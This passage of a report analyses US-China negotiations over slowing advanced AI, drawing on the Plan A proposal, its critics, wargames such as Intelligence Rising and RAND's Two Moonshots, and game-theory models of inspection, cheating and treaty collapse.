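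To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the American and Chinese governments make an agreement that applies mostly to the American side. China gets to check that American AI is developing slowly, and because China has few chips, most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also get the previous generation of American models, or a share of the gains from American economic growth.

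In the example, a threat like this works by lowering the American fallback. Suppose the United States sees no risk from AI but a 10% chance that China would start a war that left both sides with nothing. The American fallback drops from 80 to 72. A deal worth 90 then leaves up to 18 for China, more than the 14 it could expect from racing. A threat of war could therefore produce a deal that a warning about AI could not.

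China would suffer from the war too, so the Americans might guess that it would accept 14 rather than fight if they called its bluff. The report presents the story as a plausible future, not a prediction. Nobody had to play the American president and decide whether to give in, so the story is weaker evidence than even a single game.

Force changed the balance of compute in Optimal China, where conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, became more important because a month of its production was now a larger share of the world's compute. An attack on data centres can therefore weaken a leader's position without settling the race, while giving both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

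### Whether any terms would suit both capitals

In the first game the American government already wanted a deal, and the written version of Plan A makes the same assumption. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario gives America wisdom and foresight by "narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. The project team spent much of its effort explaining why China would agree. The example suggests that American consent is harder to get than Chinese consent, and critics have focused much of their criticism on this point.

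Friedman argues that Washington would refuse the terms most likely to attract Beijing. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the front. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would put off Beijing, which would see it as a way to hold China back. Friedman concludes that verification can't create a bargaining range if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

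That is true, but verification can also make a pause more valuable. If a pause that either side could easily break were worth only 65, and a well-monitored one 90, monitoring would make a deal possible in the example, where the fallbacks add up to 70. It wouldn't help if the United States demanded 80 and China 30. So whether Friedman's objection holds depends largely on how much each government would insist on, which depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

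The commentator Zvi discusses a similar objection in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One critic, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another, Prakash, adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, Zvi writes, there is probably no deal that both countries would accept, unless the United States got a lot in return for giving up its lead.

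In the example, an equal split of 90 would give each country 45. The United States would prefer that to racing only if it thought racing had at least a 44% chance of destroying everything. Some AI researchers think the risk is that high, but an American president would have to believe it too. Zvi is more hopeful than the critics, because many peace treaties looked impossible until the two sides signed them, and very capable AI would leave a lot to gain from a deal. The two countries could also trade in other things, such as their shares of the world's robots, which they adjust in the Plan A scenario.

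*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong review that drew the best reply from the Plan A team, questions whether China would think it needed a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and drones. A confident, rising China might not believe that an eight-month lead would let the United States dominate it, even if that were true.

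One author conceded that the argument for Chinese consent would be much weaker if China caught up. But the author added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind generally wants one more than the side in the lead. Any change in the race that makes one government less interested in a deal should therefore make the other more interested.

The reply works well against the claim that China would never agree. It works less well against Friedman, because a deal needs both governments to want it at the same time. In Optimal China, for example, the side that was behind wanted a deal badly and still didn't get one. The reply also assumes that each government knows whether it is ahead or behind. If China wrongly thinks it is catching up while the United States rightly thinks it is winning, neither will see much need for a deal.

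The interests of China's leaders may also differ from those of the country as a whole. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader objected that a pause could make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, the people who would have to sign it. Another commenter answered that without a pause these leaders would lose the race to superintelligence, which would put them in much greater danger of losing power or even their lives. The commenter thought the leaders didn't yet see it that way and regarded AI as just another important economic and military technology.

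Friedman doubts that China's leaders will change their minds just because the danger becomes clearer. They might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that came with foreign inspectors, limits on the military and less power for the Party. In the example, China would then value a point that it controls alone more than a point that it shares, and the bargaining range could be empty even if the American government is worried.

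The American side also has more than one decision-maker. In a game, one person can accept a deal for the United States, but Friedman points out that a real president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the private companies that own the data centres, and would need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty. The project expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, since they would gain the most power without it. A company close to winning may have a far better fallback than the country does.

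China could accept an offer without sharing the American fear. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit just from slowing America down, so it might sign and carry on in secret. In the first game, China may have joined out of shared fear or for its own advantage, because its weak fallback would have been reason enough to join.

### How a pause changes the fallbacks

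A deal that suits both governments when they sign it may not suit them later. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives figures for how the balance of compute shifts. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute, China has 8%, and other countries have 12%. By 2040 in the Plan A scenario, the US share has fallen to 35%, while China's has risen to 20% and other countries' to 45%. China also catches up in algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish them.

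If the two countries started racing again in 2040, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China, down from ten times as much. Suppose, very roughly, that each country's share of the future matches its share of their combined compute, and that racing still carries a 30% risk. The American fallback would drop from about 64 to about 45, while the Chinese one would rise from about 6 to about 25. An American government that looked ahead would want something in return for that loss before it signed.

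It would have good reason to look ahead. Friedman notes that the project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Plan A tries to solve this by making the gains in compute reversible. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Both would also store some chips in the old proportions, so the United States would then regain its tenfold advantage. China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips.

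Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres if the deal were broken. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The critique considers this a weaker arrangement than nuclear deterrence, in which fear of retaliation discourages both sides from striking first, because here that fear would discourage China from punishing the United States for breaking the agreement.

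The LessWrong review adds that the two governments would want to know how they would settle smaller disputes before anybody destroyed anything. Plan A leaves most of this to bargaining between governments. The reviewer suspects that no voting rule would be acceptable to both, since neither would want to be outvoted or to let a third country decide. A project member replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The member also argued that governments would be better off than they are now even if they dealt with disputes case by case.

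### Smaller deals

Some critics would start with agreements that leave the balance of power largely unchanged. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, and recommends talks limited to the most extreme risks. It argues that such talks have a better chance than before because China has begun to take these risks more seriously, citing Shanghai AI Lab's development of its own tests for them as an example. Friedman likewise suggests crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangerous abilities, and limited access to civilian data centres, with some relief from export controls in return.

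These offers require less of the leader, so an American government that saw little risk in racing might still accept them. In the example, a hotline that put a burden of 1 on the United States and made an accidental war slightly less likely could be worthwhile even if the American fallback was 80. But a hotline wouldn't have stopped the AIs in Optimal China. China needed the Americans to slow down to do that.

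Kokotajlo now favours having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so he expects slowing American companies to slow Chinese ones too. The United States could then show restraint without waiting for China to sign an agreement, but only if the US government already wanted to slow down.

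## When offers were ignored, came too late or were never made

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in almost all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety, though sometimes not until halfway through. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games.

Some players expected to gain more from racing than from a deal. Others wanted a deal but started negotiating with hardly any time left. In RAND's exercises, players could recommend an offer to China, but nobody in the exercise could answer it. Better evidence about the dangers of AI might change the mind of a government that wants to race, but it does little to help one that starts negotiating too late.

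### What players thought was at stake

The six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario show how American officials might divide over whether to make an offer at all. In the first turn, the players face a Chinese crash programme and worry that the United States will lose the race. In the second, an American company claims to have reached AGI, and the players consider that the United States may have won.

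The players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable, which might be unrealistic, and the company's claim that its system was AGI, which it had an obvious interest in making. According to Predd and colleagues, players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They also debated exactly how American security would suffer if China developed AGI first.

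Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or countering China's progress. Proposals for removing bottlenecks included investing capital, relaxing energy regulations, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance.

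This seems to conflict with the argument, made in defence of Plan A, that the side falling behind usually wants a deal more. One explanation is that the worried players thought the United States could still win if it sped up. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets the whole future, worth 100, and the United States has a 60% chance of being first at its present pace and an 80% chance if it speeds up. A deal that guaranteed it 65 would be better than staying at its present pace, but worse than speeding up.

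A player who thought racing had a 30% chance of destroying everything would value acceleration at only 56, and would prefer the deal. The two players in this example agree about who is likely to win, but they disagree about the offer because one of them thinks winning is dangerous. The deal becomes the better choice once a player puts the risk above about 19%, or above a lower figure if acceleration itself makes an accident more likely.

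Players' views of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. If the winner of the race got only 60 and the loser 40, accelerating would raise the expected American payoff from 52 to 56, a gain of 4 points instead of 20. An official who believed this would have much less reason to risk a confrontation.

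Players who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. A US president may be able to cut procedures short in Washington but not in Beijing. Urgent officials therefore probably prefer measures their country can take alone, even if they would accept a deal given more time to negotiate.

The published summary of the six runs omits how many people held each view. No one assigned the players their beliefs, so people who already distrusted China may have chosen both the belief and the policy that went with it. Still, the pattern is consistent with the pair of AI Futures games, in which an American government that feared AI proposed a pause and one that didn't fear it kept racing.

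### Players who saw the danger and deployed anyway

In almost all games of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy the transformative technology whether it wanted to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team do so because of imminent safety concerns, even though many of these players knew about AI safety before the game and had argued for it while playing companies.

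Companies that were close to the final technology tended either to ignore safety until the very end or to look for someone to share the burden. They assigned most of their researchers to reaching the next level of AI, sometimes in secret. Then they rushed to complete the safety research and urged other teams to help. Such a company might sincerely want everyone to be more careful, but it was asking for help with a system it was already preparing to deploy.

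The rules help explain why waiting alone was unattractive. Several teams often reached the transformative technology on the final turn. Each then rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to make the story end badly. A team that waited removed one source of danger, but its rival could still cause a catastrophe or win.

Suppose two teams each have a system with a 70% chance of being safe. If both deploy safely, they split a future worth 100 equally. If only one deploys, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The table shows what one team can expect.

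| What the teams do | Chance that no system is unsafe | This team's share if all goes well | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 49% | 50 | 24.5 |
| This team waits, the rival deploys | 70% | 20 | 14 |
| This team waits with a guaranteed share of 40 | 70% | 40 | 28 |
| Both wait until each system is 90% safe | 81% | 50 | 40.5 |
| This team deploys, the rival waits | 70% | 80 | 56 |

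A team that waits alone makes the world safer but leaves itself worse off. Both teams do much better if they both wait than if they both deploy, but each would do better still by deploying while the other waits. This makes a promise to delay hard to rely on at this stage, even between teams that understand the danger equally well.

A guarantee for the loser could make waiting more attractive. In the example, a team that expected at least 35 after a rival's victory would do no worse by waiting than by deploying alongside the rival. After years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to regard an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical if one AI system becomes dominant. Without such an agreement, a trailing government may see its rival's victory as a threat to its existence. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to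 stop the leader from finishing.

A government could thus promise its rival a tolerable future instead of offering to limit anyone's compute. Each side would still have to accept that a political system it opposes might last indefinitely, and the facilitators found that both had trouble committing to this.

The final turn probably makes players more reckless. A team that waits on that turn gives up its chance to win and has no later turn to benefit from its caution. A real company or government would have to live with the consequences, and might have more than one chance to reconsider. On the other hand, players who wait give up nothing of their own, whereas a real leader might be giving up enormous wealth or power.

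Players had more success when they stopped earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before AGI, or before the equivalent collection of AI services, often prevented a catastrophe because it left time to check that the AI was safe. A team that pauses at that stage has no finished system to give up, and may have several turns to see whether its rival has also stopped. The facilitators add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Groups that paused may also have been more careful in other ways, which could partly explain their success.

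### Talks that began in the endgame

Many teams eventually tried to negotiate. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to talks near the end of the game, but the two sides usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think players had the best chance of success when they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several simulated years, and then agreed on treaties with rigorous verification.

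The delay was partly because players didn't worry about the most serious risks until late in the game. In the first couple of turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. They turned to catastrophic risks as the AI became more advanced. Even when companies were close to the final technology, some government players still focused on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons.

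The latest products cause real problems, but a government team that uses both of its policy actions on them has none left for a treaty about the next products. In the turn before a presidential election, the American team also sometimes used its actions solely to improve its party's chances. Elections come every second turn, so this could take up half of the game.

Governments also had to gain some control over their companies before they could offer to restrain them. The facilitators found that cooperation usually required a government to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. The Chinese team could do this fairly easily, and Chinese companies often cooperated without it. Facilitators made American attempts at nationalisation pass extra tests, which represented opposition in Congress or lawsuits by the company.

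American teams therefore rarely took full control, and usually tried only late in the game. They often ended up in a partnership in which the company still decided when to deploy its most advanced AI. An American president who offered China a pause halfway through such a game might not have been able to deliver it. A Chinese team could probably have made a similar offer earlier, but it would still have needed an American partner that could keep its side of the deal.

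In some games, the governments did little and left the race to their companies. American companies then had a good chance of reaching the transformative technology well before Chinese ones, but safety often suffered, and China sometimes responded with force. An offer of restraint from one government to the other might have been useful.

Other changes late in the game made terms harder to settle. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could erase the research lead in a single turn. Terms that seemed fair to the leader in the negotiation phase might look far too generous, or not generous enough, once the facilitator resolved everyone's actions. Such a theft sometimes led to escalation and sometimes led the two blocs to negotiate.

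Teams also couldn't easily exchange safety research at the last minute. Some labs were far ahead of others, and some kept their safety work secret because it might reveal how to build more capable AI. Researchers needed time to adapt a safety method to a system it wasn't designed for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments and companies can't leave this kind of cooperation until the end, even if some of them contribute less than others.

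Meanwhile, the wider world usually became less stable. In a typical example, global stability started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Everyone loses if it reaches zero. The growing danger gave players another reason to want a deal, but a late negotiation might also have to deal with a military crisis, unemployment and stolen technology in addition to limits on AI.

Negotiations were also too slow for the crisis in a separate set of exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which governments needed to cooperate because the risks and the AI models crossed borders. It recommends setting up international arrangements in advance that governments can activate quickly.

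In those sessions, governments also depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. A government that doesn't know what its own company has built can hardly say what it is offering to limit. Shamir and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to public funding and government purchases so that officials can get more information. Doing this before a crisis would leave them less to find out while negotiating.

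### How much of the lateness comes from the clock

Intelligence Rising may understate how much time governments would have. Each turn represents about two years but takes 40 to 75 minutes, including the facilitator's explanations. Real diplomats might have many months and a large staff to negotiate an agreement that players fail to reach in the last half-hour of a game.

But the AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to take only months. If AI progress is that fast, real governments might have little more chance than the players did to work out detailed terms. So the failure of late talks in Intelligence Rising is a useful warning about a fast race, but weaker evidence about a slow one.

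The case for starting early also rests on the facilitators' judgement. They had written up 17 of the 43 games on the forms provided, and otherwise relied mainly on memory and on reports to some clients. Only a few games had agreements to compare. The groups that built trust early may have been unusually cooperative and might have reached a deal even if they had started later. A facilitator could test this by giving similar groups the same crisis, with some starting several turns before the end and others on the last turn.

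Still, there are good reasons to expect cooperation to be easier early on. Governments can begin with modest steps, such as sharing research findings or coordinating safety work, while neither is close to winning. Each then learns something about how the other behaves before much depends on it. Starting early also leaves time to prepare the registers and monitoring equipment that a compute cap would need.

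In some games, governments took strong action on safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. Presidential elections could also undo years of work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements. They also found that American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so the games may overstate this effect.

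Even groups that reached the most successful agreements could still lose. When the parties had slowed development, kept to the agreement and waited until they were highly confident that the AI was safe, the facilitator typically still rolled a die to decide how the story ended. The roll represented the remaining difficulty of making such AI safe and of governing the world afterwards. According to the facilitators, early agreement improved the odds of a good outcome.

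### Exercises in which nobody can answer

Nobody in Two Moonshots plays China, so the players' recommendations of an entente are not offers that Beijing ignored or refused. The format may also prevent some offers, because players who assume that China would refuse may never recommend an approach, and nobody in the room can correct them. In Intelligence Rising, an American player with the same doubt can ask the Chinese team during the negotiation phase. Asking doesn't use up a policy action, and the answer may reveal terms that the Americans had not considered. The Chinese team could also lie, or claim to be interested to gain time.

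RAND's format has an advantage over the others for studying how offers begin, because its players have to discuss their disagreements before recommending anything. In the AI Futures exercise, a single person may play the whole American government and can propose a pause without persuading a defence secretary who wants to accelerate. Girven describes the discussions and moments of hesitation in RAND's sessions as part of the data they produce. A game with one player per country would not show an offer that officials discussed but never made.

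RAND could combine the two approaches by giving the group's recommended offer to a second group playing China's leaders, then returning their answer to the first. The Chinese group would need to debate the offer before replying, which might take another two hours. RAND could then distinguish an offer that Washington never made from one that Beijing rejected, and see whether either side would change its mind after hearing from the other.

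## Agreements that players signed and then broke in secret

In a few games of Intelligence Rising, teams signed an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defections from these agreements were common. They describe how a team could cheat and what tended to happen next, but they don't say how many treaties there were or how many teams cheated.

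### The defection check

If the American and Chinese teams negotiate a treaty and the companies join it, the facilitator can run an optional defection check by asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, so that no party knows the others' answers. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be, which depends on how much effort went into verification. Cheating would presumably be easy under a treaty that only mentions inspections and hard under one with a well-prepared inspectorate.

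Usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity secretly broke the agreement. Such a team has the most to gain, since a team with few researchers couldn't get far in secret.

Even so, most teams may have kept their word. If four parties sign a treaty and each has an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that at least one will cheat. Every additional signatory makes cheating by somebody more likely, which is a problem for any treaty that has to include companies as well as governments.

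In the facilitators' example of deception, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues the forbidden research. American companies in the game acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, because the Chinese companies tended to support the state when it asked.

An American president could therefore keep a treaty in good faith while an American company broke it. China would find it hard to distinguish the company's violation from cheating by the president, so it would need a way to check how well the US government was policing its own companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not address this problem.

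Rigorous audits of the companies might have helped, but the facilitators say that players rarely made them a priority. This was probably partly because each team had only two policy actions per turn. Teams relied heavily on spying instead, and a secret project's success often depended on whether rivals hacked it. Hacking can expose a violation, but it also lets the hacker steal or sabotage the research, so a government that allowed it as a form of verification would give its rival much more access than an inspector would get.

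### How one treaty fell apart

The players of one online game wrote that the American team spent six simulated years working towards a treaty that failed. Under the treaty, the United States would stop Alphabet from researching more capable AI, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The treaty had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance that they could oversee each other's compliance. Companies that no player controlled hadn't signed it and continued their research.

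China, meanwhile, was building up its cyber power and nearly won the game that way. The American team privately told Alphabet that it would ignore any research the company did on autonomous cyberweapons. Alphabet went further and began work on AGI. It did so in public, which its player later called a mistake. The player had wanted to keep the research secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked.

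China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The scandal also helped a populist win the American presidency, and the new president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still won, and after years of safety checks it successfully deployed advanced AI and used it to rule the world.

China hadn't been entirely straightforward either. An early draft of the treaty contained a Chinese promise not to hack. China's player left it out of the next draft, and the American player, who was in a hurry, signed without noticing. So the cyber build-up that frightened the Americans didn't violate the signed treaty.

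Better inspections of Alphabet would have made little difference, since everyone learned of the violation at once. The American team allowed cheating because it feared losing in an area the treaty didn't cover. One of its players later regretted this, realising that a Chinese victory would have been better than a catastrophe for everyone. By the time the player understood what Alphabet was doing, the team had used both its actions and had about two minutes left in the turn.

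According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, defections from hastily drafted agreements often led to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes of a game. Even agreements backed by governments that had taken control of their companies could collapse this way. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their AI quickly. Teams deciding whether to sign therefore had to weigh the danger of a broken treaty against the danger of having none.

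### How good the inspections have to be

Whether a treaty is worth breaking depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket when inspectors check more than one passenger in 20.

The same reasoning works for a treaty. Let G be what a government gains from cheating if nobody finds out, and L what it loses if somebody does, both compared with keeping the treaty. Let d be the probability of detection. On average, cheating brings (1 − d) × G − d × L. Compliance pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means that

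d ≥ G ÷ (G + L).

If L is 5, deterring a secret project worth 10 requires a detection probability of 67%. If the same project is worth 50 because AGI is now close, the required probability rises to 91%. The inspections agreed at signing are then no longer enough, even if inspectors are still as likely to detect cheating as they were at the time.

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Detection needed if L = 5 | Detection needed if L = 25 |
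|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 67% | 29% |
| 50 | 91% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 80% |

A larger penalty could offset the larger gain. In the example, inspections that catch 67% of cheats are still enough at a gain of 50 if the loss rises from 5 to 25. But penalties may become weaker as AGI approaches. A company that cheats on the last turn of Intelligence Rising can't be punished on a later turn, and a government that gains decisive power may be impossible to punish. As the loss approaches zero, the required detection probability approaches 100%.

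The facilitators noticed a similar problem with promises about what happens after the race. China might promise to let Western states build their own advanced AI if it won, but it could break that promise after winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the two sides would have to build safeguards into the AI beforehand and check that they were there, which would require unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology.

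The right value of d is usually that of the weakest part of the inspection regime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose they would discover 95% of forbidden training runs at declared data centres but only 40% of those at hidden ones. With L at 5, inspections would deter projects worth up to 95 at declared sites but only those worth up to about 3.3 at hidden ones, so adding cameras at the declared sites wouldn't help.

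Detection also has to lead to a response. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter a violation. In the formula, L stays at zero if nobody acts on a detection.

Inspections can sometimes deter cheating even if they miss most of it. If undetected cheating would gain a country only 0.7 and detection would lose it 1.5, a detection probability of about 32% is enough. Cheating would then succeed 68% of the time, but the expected loss from getting caught would outweigh the expected gain. Governments can also make a treaty more worth keeping. In Gan's model of a pause, verified safety research by both sides makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

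Fast detection can directly reduce what a country gains by breaking an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. If monitors noticed a violation almost immediately, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive. Few violations would gain much in that time, provided the monitoring worked as designed.

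False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating. Suppose a country that complies has a 20% chance of being falsely accused, which does it 2 points of harm. Compliance then brings −0.4 on average instead of zero, and with G at 10 and L at 5 the necessary detection probability rises from 67% to 69%. The effect on the inspector may matter more. False alarms burden the inspector too, so an inspector who felt sure the other side was complying would prefer to stop inspecting, and the other side could then cheat safely.

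Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance how sensitive the checks will be. This is a reason to write the inspection schedule into an AI treaty. Governments that decide each year whether to inspect may stop just when cheating becomes most attractive.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The inspection model takes the gain from cheating as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, derive it from the race itself. Their basic model makes these assumptions:

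- Two countries with the same payoffs each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between careful and accelerated development.
- Exactly one of them develops AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B.
- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country whose rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.
- If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or going to war.
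- Both countries have the same information and agree about the risks and benefits.

A country that breaks an agreement to be careful raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), but it also brings a loss of c. If the gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful.

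If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, for example, the benefit of accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared loss is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 74 | 54 |
| The rival alone accelerates | 26 | 6 |
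| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

In RAND's model, a country suffers a loss, c, if either country accelerates. When c is 10, breaking the agreement raises a country's payoff from 60 to 74. When c is 30, it lowers the payoff to 54, so neither country gains by cheating first. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, that is true only if c is large enough and each country expects the other to be careful. A country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because it will suffer the loss either way.

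The two models can be combined. Suppose that if a country's cheating is detected in time, an open race follows. With c at 10, the country gains 14 if its cheating goes undetected and loses 10 if it is detected, so inspectors need to catch at least 58% of cheats. If the value of being first doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, the gain rises to 44 and inspectors need to catch at least 81%.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each country promises to be careful but threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Suppose for simplicity that progress before AGI is worth the same whatever the countries do. With c at 10, keeping the agreement is worth 60. A country that cheats gets 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, because the rival then retaliates. Cheating has the higher expected value if the chance of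 AGI in a single round is above 10 ÷ 24, or about 42%.

Two governments might therefore keep a treaty for years and break it when they think AGI is close, even if neither has become less trustworthy. The study keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round. If the chance were rising, each government could foresee that the other would soon be tempted to cheat, and might cheat earlier to avoid being second. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation is easier if careful development brings better returns in the meantime, and that retaliation can deter cheating only if countries can detect the cheating.

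The study deliberately leaves out a lot, including private information and differences between the two countries. For Intelligence Rising, the most important omission may be companies, since the study assumes that governments control the pace of development. In the game, a company could break a treaty that its government wanted to keep. The company might gain most of A while the whole world suffered c, in which case it would take a much stronger deterrent to stop the company than to stop its government.

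### Agreements that ended in the open

Some agreements fail openly rather than through secret cheating. When an election in Intelligence Rising replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, the American team often abandoned the previous president's strategy in the next turn. The change could be sharper late in the game if AI had become a major political issue.

Facilitators decided elections with dice, taking into account factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. A treaty's future after an election depended largely on how the players imagined the new president, and their portrayals of Republican presidents varied a lot. The games therefore don't measure how often a real president would leave a treaty. China's policy was more consistent, but the players came mostly from Europe and North America and may have imagined a steadier Chinese government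 than the real one.

Even a moderate chance of withdrawal after each election can make a treaty unlikely to last a whole game. If half of elections change the party in power and 60% of the new presidents drop the treaty, it has a 70% chance of surviving each election and a 34% chance of surviving the three elections in a six-turn game. Perfect inspections wouldn't improve these odds, because inspections detect secret violations and these presidents withdraw openly.

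An approaching election could also encourage the other side to cheat in secret. If a cheat mainly stands to lose the treaty's future benefits, a 30% chance that the treaty will end anyway reduces that loss. With G at 10, a drop in L from 5 to 3.5 raises the necessary detection probability from 67% to 74%. China might start a secret programme before an American election simply as insurance, and an American government that discovered it would probably see it as proof of bad faith.

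A pause also failed in a game designed to test the animal movement's strategies against rapid progress in AI. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the exercise, which 19 of the movement's leaders played in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers adapted it from the AI Futures Project's exercise and ran four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, and American companies achieved AGI after the second round.

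In a game described by Sentient Futures, the United States tightened chip export controls, while China sped up its own chip production and made a deal with the EU for components. The players agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food, and by the last round a world war seemed close. Sentient Futures gives no reason for the collapse, so the game doesn't help explain why such agreements fail. The cause might have been secret cheating, an open withdrawal or a dispute over something else.

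### Whether the question produces the cheating

The defection check may cause some of the cheating it reveals. A team that has just signed a treaty might not think of breaking it until the facilitator privately offers the option and indicates how easy it would be. Some players may also take the question as a hint that cheating would make the game more interesting. Players risk little by cheating, since the game is nearly over and nobody will hold them to the agreement the next day.

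Arms-control officials have long made a similar complaint about mathematical models of inspection. According to Avenhaus, they object that analysts always assume a state might cheat even though it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated. That is a good defence of the models, which only compare options, but it is less convincing for a game, because asking real people whether they want to cheat can change what they do.

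Some of the evidence doesn't depend on facilitators asking players about defection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams behaved deceptively in most games, often criticising others in public for things similar to what they were doing in private. The ordinary rules already allowed secret research, so a company could break a treaty without being asked. In the online game with Alphabet, players don't mention a defection check in their accounts, but the American team considered cheating because it feared China's cyber power.

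The check therefore suggests that some player will probably try cheating when it is available and promises a large advantage. It provides little evidence of how often real governments would cheat. They would have more to lose, but their advisers and intelligence agencies might raise the option without prompting.

To measure the effect of the question, facilitators could give similar groups the same treaty and use the defection check with only half of them. The other groups would have to think of cheating themselves and spend their own research or a policy action on it. If they cheated much less, the question would account for much of the cheating in the groups that got the check.

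Facilitators could also vary the chance of detection and tell players the odds. The inspection model predicts that teams will cheat less as detection becomes more likely, and that deterring them will take a higher chance of detection on the final turn than on the second. If teams cheated equally often whatever the odds, they would probably be doing it for the drama, and designers would learn little about how to protect a real treaty from improving inspections in the game.

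## Why offers looked like tricks, and what makes one believable

A player who expects secret cheating will doubt even a sincere offer, because an insincere one could be worded the same way. A rival that proposes a pause may be afraid of AI, but it may also be behind and need time, want its inspectors inside the other side's data centres, or intend to break a promise it expects the other side to keep.

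Accounts of the exercises describe what teams offered and did in much more detail than why their rivals doubted them. Arms control scholars have studied such doubts more closely, using models and diplomatic records. Their work can suggest what a player should look for in an offer, but not how players behave.

### How sure a rival has to be

Suppose China would gain 14 by accepting a sincere American offer and lose 20 by accepting a trick, because it would slow down while the Americans carried on. If p is the probability that the offer is sincere, accepting pays when

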